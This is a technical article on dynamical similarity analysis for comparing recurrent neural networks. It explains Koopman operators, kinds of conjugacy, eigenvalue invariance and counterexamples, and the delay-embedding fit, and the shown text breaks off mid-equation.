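# Koopman spectra and what dynamical similarity analysis treats as the same dynamics

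## Recurrent networks, changes of coordinates and the Koopman operator

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) scores how similarly two systems change over time, using recordings of their activity. It fits a linear model to each recording and measures how nearly a rotation or reflection can turn one model into the other. Mitchell Ostrow, Adam Eisen, Leo Kozachkov and Ila Fiete proposed it in *Beyond Geometry* (2023) to determine whether two neural networks perform a computation by the same process or only produce activity that looks similar when plotted. Methods that compare the shape of the activity, such as Procrustes analysis, can't distinguish these two cases.

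Dynamical similarity analysis usually compares recurrent neural networks, either artificial ones or models of brain circuits. Its justification comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of rules that move a state forward in time, and in particular from the Koopman operator, which replaces a nonlinear rule for states with a linear rule for measurements of those states.

### Why the units of two networks do not line up

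A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a network whose activity at one moment feeds into its activity at the next. Its update rule is s(t) = F(s(t−1), x(t)), where s is the state (the list of all the units' activities), x is the input and F is a nonlinear function that training adjusts. The output is a weighted sum of the activities.

Suppose two such networks learn the same task from different random starting weights. Comparing unit 12 of one with unit 12 of the other is pointless, because the numbering is arbitrary. Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, point out that reordering the hidden units within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A network of 64 units and one of 256 can't be matched one-to-one at all. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic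 Vector Field Alignment*, consider it nearly impossible to match the neurons recorded in two animals.

Reordering is the mildest version of the problem. If we apply any invertible map to the state space and rewrite the update rule and readout to compensate, the output stays the same for every input. The task by itself therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates, and a sensible comparison has to rely on properties that do not depend on them.

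Researchers look for the mechanism in a fairly narrow sense, meaning the layout of the places where activity settles or circulates and the routes between them. This layout does not identify the particular connections that produce it. A *fixed point* is a state that the update rule maps to itself. It is stable if nearby states return to it, and a saddle if states approach it along some directions and leave along others. A *line attractor* is a continuous line of fixed points that draws in nearby activity, so position along the line can hold a graded quantity such as accumulated evidence. A *ring attractor* is a line attractor with its ends joined, and is the standard model of how the brain tracks head direction. A *limit cycle* is a closed loop that activity travels around repeatedly.

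In the three-bit memory task, three input channels carry occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs must hold the value of the last pulse on its own channel, so there are 2³ = 8 possible memories. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, found that a typical trained network has eight stable fixed points, roughly at the corners of a cube, with saddle points between them that steer activity to the right corner after a pulse.

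They trained 2,880 networks on each task, varying the architecture, activation function, size, regularisation and random seed. A standard measure of shape, based on the linear map that best correlates two sets of activities, grouped the memory networks by architecture and activation function. They then reduced each network to a graph with fixed points as nodes. Each edge gave the probability that a state nudged off one fixed point would end up at another, estimated from 100 nudges per point. By that measure the architectures looked very similar. The result slightly overstates the similarity, because they discarded the networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number (under 10% of the population), but this is unlikely to account for the contrast with the shape measure.

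Ostrow and colleagues compare DSA with Procrustes analysis, a measure of shape. Procrustes analysis takes two tables of recorded states, X and Y, whose columns correspond moment by moment, and finds the rotation or reflection C that minimises ‖X − CY‖, the square root of the summed squared differences. The formula does not use the order of the columns in time, so shuffling both tables in the same way leaves the score unchanged, even though the shuffled recordings no longer contain any dynamics.

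A method like that can find a difference where the dynamics agree, as with the memory networks. It can also miss a real difference. To illustrate this, Ostrow and colleagues took three model networks of perceptual decisions, each with a different mechanism, from earlier work by Galgali, Sahani and Mante. The first has a pair of stable fixed points, the second has a line attractor, and the third has a single stable fixed point at the origin. An optimiser had tuned the inputs to the second and third so that their average trajectories were indistinguishable from those of the first.

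### Conjugacy, smooth conjugacy and orbital equivalence

To say that two systems have the same dynamics in different coordinates, mathematicians use *conjugacy*. Let f be the update rule of one system and g that of the other. They are conjugate if there is an invertible map h from the first state space to the second such that

h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x,

or h∘f = g∘h for short. Stepping and then translating gives the same result as translating and then stepping.

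For example, let f(x) = 0.5x and, for positive y, let g(y) = √y. The map h(x) = 2ˣ connects them, since 2 to the power 0.5x is the square root of 2ˣ. Starting from 4, the first system gives 4, 2, 1, 0.5. Starting from 2⁴ = 16, the second gives 16, 4, 2, 1.41. Each entry of the second list is 2 raised to the corresponding entry of the first, and the fixed point at 0 corresponds to the fixed point at 1. Although f is linear and g is not, the two systems differ only in their coordinates.

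The same idea can be used to make test cases, by choosing any f and any invertible h and defining g as h∘f∘h⁻¹. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), who argue in *Beyond DSA* that DSA is not a valid test of conjugacy, do this with the logistic map f(x) = kx(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1. They use h(x) = x + θ sin(πx), which is invertible when |θ| < 1/π.

Invertibility on its own is too weak a demand. Let h(x) = 1/x, with h(0) = 0. This map is invertible and carries halving onto doubling, step for step, because 1/(0.5x) = 2 × (1/x). But halving pulls everything towards 0 and doubling drives everything away from it, so h has matched a stable fixed point with an unstable one. The trouble is the tear at zero. *Topological conjugacy* rules it out by requiring h and its inverse to be continuous. (Godara and colleagues use the term while asking only for an invertible map, so it pays to check which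 definition a paper has in mind.)

Topological conjugacy preserves the number of fixed points, their stability, and the number of steps in a repeating cycle. It allows the state space to be bent and stretched, and it does not preserve how fast activity settles. For example, the map h(x) = x³ carries x → 0.5x onto y → 0.125y, because (0.5x)³ = 0.125x³. Both h and its inverse, the cube root, are continuous, so the two systems are topologically conjugate even though the second converges to its fixed point three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. This is a serious limitation for hypotheses about time constants.

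*Smooth conjugacy* also requires h and its inverse to be differentiable. The cube root fails at 0, where its slope is infinite. Differentiating h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) at a fixed point p gives h′(p)f′(p) = g′(h(p))h′(p), and since h′(p) cannot be zero, the slopes f′(p) and g′(h(p)) must be equal. Smooth conjugacy therefore allows any smooth change of coordinates, even a curved one, but preserves the rate at which activity approaches or leaves each fixed point. In several dimensions, the eigenvalues of the linearised rule must match instead of the slope.

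*Orbital equivalence* is looser about time. It asks only that h match the trajectories as curves, travelled in the same direction, and allows the two systems to move along them at different speeds. The usual statement is in continuous time, where f and g give velocities. In the smooth version that Chen and colleagues use, the condition is

Dh(x) f(x) = c(x) g(h(x)), with c(x) > 0,

where Dh is the matrix of partial derivatives of h and c is the local ratio of speeds. If c equals 1 everywhere, the condition becomes smooth conjugacy. Take two points going round the same circle, one at one turn per second and the other at three. They are orbitally equivalent, with h the identity and c = 1/3. They are not conjugate, because a conjugacy would carry a loop that takes one second onto another loop that takes one second.

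All these definitions apply to a fixed rule, but an RNN's input changes the rule from moment to moment. The usual solution is to hold the input constant and compare the networks one input condition at a time.

### Observables, eigenfunctions and eigenvalues

Finding h directly means searching through an enormous space of functions. The Koopman operator offers an indirect approach. Budišić, Mohr and Mezić (2012), in *Applied Koopmanism*, describe it as a change from the dynamics of states to the dynamics of observables. An *observable* is any number computed from the state: one unit's activity, the square of that activity, the average over all units. Given an update rule f, the *Koopman operator* K sends an observable u to its value one step later:

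(Ku)(x) = u(f(x)).

K is linear even when f is not. Adding two observables and then advancing one step gives the same result as advancing each by one step and then adding them, whatever the form of f. But the observables on a state space form a space of functions, which usually has infinitely many dimensions even if the state is a single number.

An *eigenfunction* of K is a nonzero observable φ that each step multiplies by a constant, φ(f(x)) = λφ(x), and the constant λ is the *Koopman eigenvalue*. For the halving map x → 0.5x, the observable x is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5. So is x², because (0.5x)² = 0.25x², and so is x³, with eigenvalue 0.125. Starting from x = 8:

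| Observable | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x² | 64 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| x³ | 512 | 64 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |

The sum x + x² has the successive values 72, 20, 6, 2. It is not an eigenfunction, because no constant factor takes each value to the next, but its two parts, x and x², each shrink by their own constant factor. When a more complicated observable is a sum of eigenfunctions like this, we can compute all its future values by multiplying each part by its eigenvalue at every step.

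The third row of the table follows from the other two. If φ₁ and φ₂ are eigenfunctions with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, then

φ₁(f(x)) φ₂(f(x)) = λ₁φ₁(x) · λ₂φ₂(x) = λ₁λ₂ · φ₁(x)φ₂(x),

so their product is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ₁λ₂, provided that the product is among the observables one admits and is not zero everywhere. Here x times x² is x³, and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Koopman eigenvalues thus come in families, and a one-dimensional system already has infinitely many. Someone who fits a model to data and finds the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.25 may have found two separate processes, or one process and its square.

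The eigenvalues also depend on which functions are allowed as observables. Budišić and colleagues note that positive powers of an eigenfunction, including fractional ones, are also eigenfunctions. If all continuous functions are allowed, |x|ᵖ is an eigenfunction of the halving map for every positive p, so every number between 0 and 1 is an eigenvalue. Allowing only functions with a power series around 0 leaves just the eigenvalues 1 (for constants), 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on.

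Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case they describe oscillation. Budišić and colleagues give the example of a system that cycles through three states. An observable is a list of three numbers, and K is a 3 × 3 matrix. Its eigenvalues are the three cube roots of 1, so multiplying by any one of them three times changes nothing, just as three steps return the system to its starting state.

Koopman eigenvalues are useful for comparing networks because conjugate systems share them, and h maps the eigenfunctions of one system to those of the other. For instance, the square-root map has the eigenfunction log₂ y with eigenvalue 0.5. This is the halving map's observable x written in the new coordinates. Renumbering the units of a network is also a change of coordinates, and Redman and colleagues write out that case.

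### Matrices with the same eigenvalues

In practice one works with a finite square matrix A, which defines the linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t). An eigenvector v of A is a direction that A only rescales, so Av = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. The state decays along v if |λ| < 1 and grows if |λ| > 1, and a complex pair of eigenvalues produces rotation.

Now describe the same system in new coordinates y = Cx, where C is an invertible matrix. The rule becomes y(t+1) = By(t) with

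B = CAC⁻¹.

This relation, *linear similarity*, is conjugacy with h(x) = Cx. It preserves eigenvalues, since Av = λv implies B(Cv) = CAv = λ(Cv). Redman and colleagues state that two matrices are conjugate in this way exactly when their eigenvalues agree, which is true if both matrices have a full set of eigenvectors. The matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) lacks a full set, and no C turns it into the matrix that halves every vector, even though both have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, repeated.

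C has to act on both sides of A. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) warn in the preprint of *Beyond Geometry* that CA alone could turn a stable fixed point into an unstable one. For instance, the matrix A with rows (0, 2) and (0.1, 0) has eigenvalues of about ±0.45, so activity decays. If C swaps the two coordinates, CA has rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 2), and activity doubles at every step along the second axis. CAC⁻¹ has rows (0, 0.1) and (2, 0) and the same eigenvalues as A.

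A matrix's eigenvalues don't determine the angles between its eigenvectors. A matrix is *normal* if it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and *non-normal* otherwise. A real matrix A is normal exactly when AAᵀ = AᵀA.

*Tutorial 5*, Ostrow and Murphy's teaching notebook on DSA, illustrates the difference with two matrices. The first, which is normal, rotates the plane by 0.1 radians per step, so a point travels round a circle in about 63 steps. The second, which is non-normal, performs the same rotation in squeezed coordinates, so the point travels round an oval four times as long as it is wide. The two matrices have the same eigenvalues and period, but the point's distance from the centre varies only on the oval.

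If we multiply both matrices by 0.95, all activity eventually dies away. Suppose each point starts at distance 1 from the origin, with the point in the non-normal system on the short axis of its oval. After 11 steps, the point in the normal system has fallen to a distance of 0.57, while the point in the non-normal system has climbed to about 2.04. That is its greatest distance, and each later peak is lower than the one before. A neuroscientist would probably describe the two systems differently, because only the non-normal one amplifies its input for a while.

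When C is a rotation or reflection, the relation B = CAC⁻¹ is called *orthogonal similarity*, and it preserves the angles between eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. So no rotation or reflection turns the circle matrix into the oval one, but a squeeze by a factor of four along one diagonal does. A comparison that allows only rotations and reflections will tell the two matrices apart, unless an earlier step has rescaled the data and removed the squeeze.

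## Choosing what counts as the same dynamics, and what Koopman eigenvalues can settle

Conjugate systems have the same Koopman eigenvalues, and the proof takes one line. Let h be a conjugacy from a system f to a system g, so that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), and let φ be an eigenfunction of g with eigenvalue λ, so that φ(g(y)) = λφ(y). Budišić and colleagues consider the observable φ∘h, which translates a state of the first system into the second and measures φ there. One step later its value is

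φ(h(f(x))) = φ(g(h(x))) = λφ(h(x)).

The first equality holds because h is a conjugacy, and the second because φ is an eigenfunction. So φ∘h is an eigenfunction of f with the same eigenvalue. It can't be zero everywhere, since h reaches every state of the second system. The same argument with h⁻¹ shows that every eigenvalue of f is also an eigenvalue of g, so the two systems have the same eigenvalues.

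The proof implicitly requires φ∘h to be an allowed observable for the first system. A continuous h is enough if the observables are the continuous functions, but if they are the smooth functions, h must be smooth too, because a conjugacy that is only topological may turn a smooth eigenfunction φ into a function φ∘h that is not smooth.

### Halving and dividing by three

The maps x → x/2 and x → x/3 on the real line are topologically conjugate. The conjugacy is h(x) = sign(x)|x|^1.585, where the exponent is log 3/log 2, so halving x divides h(x) by 3.

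The previous section showed that, on continuous observables, every number between 0 and 1 is an eigenvalue of the halving map. The same is true of x → x/3, where |x|^q has eigenvalue 3^(−q), and of x → x/10, so these eigenvalues can't be used to tell the three maps apart.

Now allow only observables that one can differentiate any number of times. Differentiating φ(x/2) = λφ(x) n times and setting x = 0 gives

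2^(−n) φ⁽ⁿ⁾(0) = λ φ⁽ⁿ⁾(0),

so λ = 2^(−n) unless the n-th derivative vanishes at 0. Could all the derivatives vanish? Then φ would have to shrink faster than any power of x near 0, whereas multiplication by a fixed λ at every halving makes it shrink like one particular power. So the only eigenvalues are the powers of 1/2, and for the other map they are the powers of 1/3. The table lists the positive eigenvalues for these two classes of observables and for one in between.

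| Observables allowed | x → x/2 | x → x/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 1 and everything between 0 and 1 | 1 and everything between 0 and 1 |
| With one continuous derivative | 1, 1/2 and everything between 0 and 1/2 | 1, 1/3 and everything between 0 and 1/3 |
| With derivatives of every order | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 1, 1/3, 1/9, 1/27, … |

The conjugacy turns the observable y, which has eigenvalue 1/3, into sign(x)|x|^1.585. This is an eigenfunction of the halving map, but it has no second derivative at 0, so it does not appear in the last row.

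Ostrow and colleagues cite the invariance of eigenvalues under topological conjugacy and infer that the DSA distance between conjugate systems will be zero, as long as the fitted models converge to the Koopman operator. Suppose we record x from the maps x(t+1) = x(t)/2 and x(t+1) = x(t)/3, which are topologically but not smoothly conjugate. A linear model fits each map exactly, and its matrix is a single number, 1/2 or 1/3. Rotations and reflections can't change that number, so the DSA distance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The inference therefore requires at least smooth conjugacy.

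The fixed point also matters for a more general reason. Mezić (2017) points out in *Koopman Operator Spectrum and Data Analysis* that around any state that is not an equilibrium, one can straighten out the flow and write down a local eigenfunction for any λ. Fixed points, and recurrences such as motion around a limit cycle, are what single out particular eigenvalues.

### Principal eigenvalues

At a stable fixed point in n dimensions, the linearised rule has n eigenvalues. Under suitable conditions, the Koopman eigenvalues for smooth observables are these n numbers and all their products. Mezić calls the original n the *principal eigenvalues*. If they are 0.9 and 0.5, the full list begins 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.6561, 0.59, 0.53, 0.5, and later includes mixed products such as 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Mezić suggests looking for the principal eigenvalues among those estimated from data, because the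 number of principal eigenvalues gives the dimension of the underlying dynamics.

Comparing two infinite lists of eigenvalues therefore only requires comparing n numbers. In *Algorithmic (Semi-)Conjugacy via Koopman Operator Theory*, Redman, Fonoberova and colleagues (2022) prove that smoothly conjugate systems that settle at a fixed point have the same principal eigenvalues. They also treat *semi-conjugacy*, in which a smooth map h satisfies h∘f = g∘h but maps a larger state space to a smaller one and so has no inverse. The one-line proof still shows that the larger system has all the eigenvalues of the smaller one, but it doesn't show the reverse.

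One of their pairs of optimisation algorithms makes a convenient example. With x² as the function to minimise, the first algorithm keeps two variables and updates them by

(x₁, x₂) → (2.6x₁ − 1.2x₂, x₁),

which has eigenvalues 2 and 0.6. The second keeps one variable and updates it by ξ → 0.6ξ. The map ξ = −x₁ + 2x₂ takes the first to the second, and it discards the growing direction altogether. The shared eigenvalue is 0.6.

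In the lemma as they state it, the principal eigenvalues of the smaller system are a subset of those of the larger one. This is slightly too strong. Let the larger system be (x, z) → (x/2, z/3) and let h(x, z) = xz. Then the smaller system is y → y/6, and its principal eigenvalue, 1/6, is the product of the larger system's principal eigenvalues, 1/2 and 1/3, but not one of them. The subset claim holds for the full lists of eigenvalues, and for the principal eigenvalues if the matrix of partial derivatives of h has full rank at the fixed point. Someone who looks for a small model inside a large network should therefore also check products of the network's principal eigenvalues.

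### Where equal eigenvalues are enough

Conjugate systems have the same Koopman eigenvalues, but people who compare networks want to infer conjugacy from equal eigenvalues. Redman and colleagues write that this converse also holds when the spectrum is discrete, meaning roughly that eigenfunctions account for all of the dynamics. Mezić recalls that von Neumann and Kolmogorov showed it does not hold for systems in general.

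The best-known positive result is the Halmos–von Neumann theorem of 1942, which concerns long-run behaviour. It applies to systems that preserve a probability distribution over their states, meaning that a state drawn from the distribution still has that distribution after a step. The observables are the functions with a finite mean square. A step can't change an observable's mean square, so every eigenvalue has size 1. If the system is also *ergodic*, meaning that every invariant set of states has probability 0 or 1, each eigenvalue has only one eigenfunction, up to a constant factor. The theorem is that two ergodic systems whose eigenfunctions suffice to build every observable are conjugate exactly when they have the same eigenvalues.

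Suppose a point moves round a circle by a fixed fraction α of a turn per step, with α irrational. The eigenvalues are e^(2πinα) for all integers n. A second rotation, by β, has the same eigenvalues only if β = α or β = 1 − α. If β = 1 − α, the second point moves at the same speed in the opposite direction, and a reflection of the circle is a conjugacy between the two rotations. The eigenvalues therefore determine whether two such rotations are conjugate.

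The theorem fails without ergodicity, because two separate circles that both turn at rate α have the same set of eigenvalues as one circle. Their spectra differ only in the number of linearly independent eigenfunctions per eigenvalue. The conjugacy in the theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because h must preserve probabilities but need not be continuous, and it can fail on a set of states of probability zero.

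The theorem holds for networks that settle at a single fixed point, but it is useless for comparing them because they all count as the same under its criterion. The only distribution such a network preserves puts all its weight on the fixed point, so every observable is effectively a constant and the only eigenvalue is 1.

### Coins, dice and chaos

Without enough eigenfunctions, the converse fails. Godara and colleagues work through a standard counterexample, a pair of Bernoulli shifts. A state of the first system is a sequence of coin tosses, infinite in both directions, and each step shifts the sequence by one place. The rule is deterministic, though it looks random to someone who sees only the current symbol. The second system is the same except that each symbol has three equally likely values.

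The Koopman operator of the coin system can be described using products of coin scores. Heads scores +1 and tails scores −1, and each product multiplies the scores at a finite set of positions. These products, together with the constant 1, form a complete set of mutually perpendicular observables. The operator leaves constants unchanged and shifts the positions in each product by one at every step, so the product for positions 0 and 3 becomes the product for positions 1 and 4, then 2 and 5, and so on, without ever returning to an earlier product.

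The die system needs two scores per position instead of one, so it has more products for each set of positions. But both systems have countably many lines, and the operator acts the same way on every line. Pairing off the lines gives a transformation that preserves lengths and angles (the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation or reflection) and turns one Koopman operator exactly into the other.

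And yet the systems are not conjugate. An invertible h would have to match the sequences that repeat every n steps, of which there are 2ⁿ for the coin and 3ⁿ for the die. In the version that Godara and colleagues prove, each state also carries a binary label that never changes, which doubles both counts:

| Period n | Coin, 2·2ⁿ | Die, 2·3ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 54 |

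The count of repeating sequences alone doesn't exclude a conjugacy of the Halmos–von Neumann kind, because these sequences have probability zero and such a conjugacy may ignore them. Kolmogorov's entropy excludes it, because a probability-preserving conjugacy can't change the rate at which a system produces new information. That rate is 1 bit per step for the coin system and log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits, for the die system.

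The transformation between the operators does not come from a map of states because it does not preserve products of observables. If h translates states, then translating the product of two observables gives the product of their translations. An arbitrary pairing of lines need not preserve products in this way. Godara and colleagues therefore propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis, which allows only alignments that a map between the state spaces could induce.

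The coin system also shows why many chaotic systems have so few eigenvalues to compare. Each step multiplies an eigenfunction by a number of size 1, so an eigenfunction that contained one of the sliding products would have to contain every other product on the same line, with weights of equal size. The mean square of that infinite sum is infinite, so no such eigenfunction exists. The only eigenvalue is 1, and its eigenfunctions are the constants.

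The same holds for every *mixing* system, in which the correlation between an observable now and any observable n steps later tends to zero as n grows. An eigenfunction's value after n steps is its present value times λⁿ, with |λ| = 1, so a non-constant eigenfunction's correlation with itself never fades, and a mixing system can't have one. *Homeomorphisms Group of Normed Vector Space* (Chekroun and Roux, 2010) cites a related result, that an ergodic map of a compact manifold projects onto a rotation of a circle exactly when it has a suitable non-constant eigenfunction. The phase of such an eigenfunction advances by the same angle at every step.

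A fitted matrix will still have eigenvalues. Suppose we stack each of the coin's scores with the two before it and find the matrix that best predicts the next stack from the present one. Two of the next stack's three entries are already in the present stack, and the new toss is unpredictable, so with unlimited data the matrix has rows (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). All its eigenvalues are 0, which is not an eigenvalue of the true Koopman operator. Scoring the die as −1, 0 and 1 gives the same matrix, so comparing the two fits shows no difference.

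But a lack of eigenvalues doesn't prove that a system is chaotic. Mezić gives an example with regular motion and a continuous spectrum. A frictionless pendulum also combines the two, because larger swings take longer and so there is no common period on which to base an eigenfunction.

### The argument for the converse within one basin

Many trained networks converge to an attractor, and for them the converse, that equal Koopman eigenvalues imply conjugacy, is more likely to hold. Ostrow and colleagues sketch an argument for it. Koopman eigenfunctions provide coordinates in which a nonlinear system becomes linear throughout the basin of an attractor, the set of states that converge to it. Two linear systems with equal eigenvalues are conjugate by a linear map. Mapping the first nonlinear system to its linear version, then to the second system's linear version, and then to the second nonlinear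 system therefore gives a conjugacy between the two nonlinear systems.

In good cases one can carry this out explicitly. Bollt, Li and colleagues (2018), in *On Matching, and Even Rectifying, Dynamical Systems through Koopman Operator Eigenfunctions*, stack as many eigenfunctions of each system as the state space has dimensions, calling the stacks G₁ and G₂, and obtain

h = G₂⁻¹∘G₁.

The halving map has eigenfunction G₁(x) = x and the square-root map has eigenfunction G₂(y) = log₂ y, both with eigenvalue 1/2. The formula gives h(x) = 2ˣ, the conjugacy found earlier.

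The eigenfunctions must correspond, though, and Bollt and colleagues stress that equal eigenvalues do not guarantee this. On the positive numbers, x(2 + sin(2π log₂ x)) is another eigenfunction of the halving map with eigenvalue 1/2, because halving x shifts the sine by exactly one period. But this function rises and falls infinitely often as x approaches 0, so it takes some values more than once, and using it in place of G₁ gives an h without an inverse. Bollt and colleagues avoid this by restricting the space of observables until each eigenvalue has a single eigenfunction, up to scale. They then need to know one pair of corresponding states to fix the scales.

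The linearising step has conditions of its own. Mezić states Poincaré's theorem, by which a rule with a convergent power series becomes linear near a stable fixed point after an equally smooth change of coordinates, provided that there is no *resonance*. In discrete time, resonance means that one principal eigenvalue equals a product of two or more. Compare

(x, y) → (x/2, y/4) and (x, y) → (x/2, y/4 + x²).

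The maps (x, y) → (x/2, y/4) and (x, y) → (x/2, y/4 + x²) have the same linearisation at the fixed point and the same list of eigenvalues. In the first, y is an eigenfunction. In the second, each step turns y into y/4 + x². Adding a multiple of x² to y cannot remove the extra term, because x² also has eigenvalue 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Adding a suitable multiple of x² log|x| removes it, but that function has no second derivative at 0. So the two systems have a once-differentiable conjugacy but no twice-differentiable one.

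The premise about linear systems is false as it stands. It holds if both matrices have a full set of eigenvectors, and the matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) from the previous section has already shown what happens otherwise. That matrix and the one that halves every vector are at least topologically conjugate, since both pull everything towards 0. With eigenvalue 1 even this much is lost. Consider two ways of updating a pair of stored numbers:

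(a, b) → (a, b) and (a, b) → (a + b, b).

Both matrices have 1 as their only eigenvalue, repeated. The first system is a memory that holds two numbers, while the second is an integrator that adds b to a at every step. Every state of the first is a fixed point, but in the second only the states with b = 0 are, so no invertible map, linear or nonlinear, can turn one system into the other. A comparison of networks should detect this kind of difference in mechanism.

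Noisy data will almost never produce a matrix that lacks a full set of eigenvectors. Matrices close to this case are a more practical worry, because their eigenvalues are very sensitive to error. For example, if the lower-left entry of the matrix with rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5) changes from 0 to 0.0001, the eigenvalues move from 0.5 to 0.51 and 0.49, which is a hundred times the change in the entry.

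Even when every step of the argument holds, the conclusion applies to one basin of attraction, and a network with several memories has several basins. The estimated eigenvalues describe the region covered by the recording. Redman and colleagues saw this when they compared two conjugate optimisation algorithms, keeping the first algorithm's starting point fixed and varying the second's. With x² as the objective, the spectra differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵ for every starting point. With −cos x, which has many minima, the spectra agreed for some starting points and differed for others, although the algorithms were the same throughout.

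### Which equivalence a research question needs

Godara and colleagues recommend choosing a similarity measure that suits the equivalence the scientific claim requires. They add that conjugacy is a strong requirement, and that a study may need only a weaker one, such as similar input–output behaviour on a task. The table lists the common cases. "Ruling out" in the table assumes accurate eigenvalues and the right class of observables, which real recordings don't always provide.

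| Question about two networks | Equivalence | What Koopman eigenvalues can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Do they have the same fixed points and cycles, with the same stability? | Topological conjugacy | A mismatch in the eigenvalues of size 1, which describe lasting rhythms, rules it out. A mismatch in decay rates does not. |
| Do they also settle at the same rates? | Smooth conjugacy | A mismatch in principal eigenvalues at corresponding fixed points rules it out. A match supports it within one basin, subject to the conditions above. |
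| Do they follow the same paths, perhaps at different speeds? | Orbital equivalence | Very little, since a change of speed changes the eigenvalues. |
| Does a small model capture part of a large network? | Semi-conjugacy | An eigenvalue of the small model that is missing from the large network's full list rules it out. |
| Do they have the same long-run statistics? | Probability-preserving conjugacy | Everything, for ergodic systems with discrete spectrum. Nothing, if both are mixing. |
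| Do their linear models amplify inputs equally, in the same geometry? | Orthogonal similarity | A mismatch rules it out. A match leaves the angles between eigenvectors open. |

A network that accumulates evidence illustrates the first two questions. If it has a perfect line attractor, one of its eigenvalues is 1 and it keeps its running total indefinitely. If that eigenvalue is 0.99, the total halves every 69 steps, and the line of fixed points is replaced by a single fixed point. These two networks are topologically different even though their eigenvalues differ by only 0.01, whereas the maps x → x/2 and x → x/3 are topologically the same with eigenvalues about 0.17 apart. So a threshold on the distance between eigenvalues can't determine whether two systems are topologically the same, however accurate the estimates are.

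## Fitting the linear model to delayed recordings

DSA uses *dynamic mode decomposition* (DMD), a least-squares method, to fit a matrix A for each system that predicts the next data vector from the present one. Each data vector stacks present and past measurements. DSA uses A in place of the Koopman operator itself. The later alignment step uses only the two fitted matrices, so a difference between two networks can affect the score only if it changes A.

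### From a recording to a matrix

A recording gives the values of n channels at successive time steps, usually over many trials. Ostrow and colleagues require evenly spaced samples. The spacing also has to be the same for both systems, because an eigenvalue λ over one step becomes λ² over two, so a network sampled at every step would differ from the same network sampled at every second step. If the sampling is very fine, the state barely moves between samples, so A is close to the identity matrix for almost any system and all distances between systems shrink.

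Many users first reduce the channels by principal component analysis, which replaces them with the few weighted sums that carry most of the variance. The next step is the *delay embedding*. If x(t) is the list of channel values at time t, the delay vector is

z(t) = (x(t), x(t−τ), …, x(t−(p−1)τ)),

with p copies spaced τ steps apart, so it has np entries. Writing one delay vector per row gives a table H, the *Hankel matrix*. Each trial loses its first (p−1)τ steps, so a trial of 100 steps with 75 copies at τ = 1 leaves only 26 delay vectors.

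The singular value decomposition then factors this table as

H = VSUᵀ.

The columns of U are the principal directions of the delay vectors. S is diagonal and contains the singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, which measure how far the data extend in each direction. The columns of V are the time courses along those directions, rescaled to the same length and orthogonal to one another.

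Truncating to *rank* r means keeping the first r columns of V. Let v(t) be the resulting list of r numbers at time t. The fit chooses the r × r matrix A that minimises the sum of ‖v(t+1) − Av(t)‖² over all pairs of successive vectors within a trial:

A = [Σ v(t+1)v(t)ᵀ] [Σ v(t)v(t)ᵀ]⁻¹.

The settings vary a good deal between studies. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, uses far fewer delays and a lower rank than Ostrow and colleagues did for the three-bit memory task. The documented default for the released package, PyPI's *dsa metric*, is one delay, which includes no past measurements because the package counts the present copy as a delay.

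| Source | Principal components | Copies p | Entries in z(t) | Rank r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrow and colleagues, memory task | 10 | 75 | 750 | 100 |
| *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, largest case | 15 | 20 | 300 | 30 |
| PyPI, defaults | none | 1 | n | all |

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* also adds a ridge penalty of α = 0.01. Such a penalty normally protects a regression against noisy directions, but it does so much less here because the columns of V are orthogonal and have length 1, so the matrix that the formula inverts is already close to the identity. Adding α to its diagonal just divides all of A by about 1 + α, or 1.01. Truncation is therefore almost the only protection against noise.

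### What the delays add

Suppose we record a single observable f at every step, with τ = 1. The value of f one step after a state s is (Kf)(s), by the definition of the Koopman operator K, and the value two steps after is (K²f)(s). If s is the state at the oldest time in the stack, the delay vector, read from oldest to newest, is

f(s), (Kf)(s), (K²f)(s), …, (K^(p−1)f)(s).

So p delayed copies of one observable are p different observables of one state. *Ergodic theory, Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Computation of Spectral Properties* (Arbabi and Mezić, 2016) treats the columns of the Hankel matrix as samples of f, Kf, K²f and so on along a trajectory. DMD then approximates K on the span of these observables.

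The first section's observable f = x + x² of the halving map, with successive values 72, 20, 6, 2, shows why this helps. With one copy, the least-squares multiplier is 0.28, which is neither of the eigenvalues in f (0.5 and 0.25). With two copies, the prediction is exact:

f(t+1) = 0.75 f(t) − 0.125 f(t−1).

The corresponding matrix has rows (0.75, −0.125) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.25. A third copy would add nothing because K²f is a linear combination of f and Kf, so the third singular value would be zero and rank 2 would be the right choice.

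One channel can even reveal the eigenvalues of channels that nobody recorded. Klus and Zhu (2024), in *Data-driven network analysis using local delay embeddings*, prove that n delayed copies of one variable recover every eigenvalue of a linear system with n variables, provided that the system passes a test they call localizability. For a two-unit network with matrix M, the activity u of one unit obeys

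u(t+1) = tr(M) u(t) − det(M) u(t−1),

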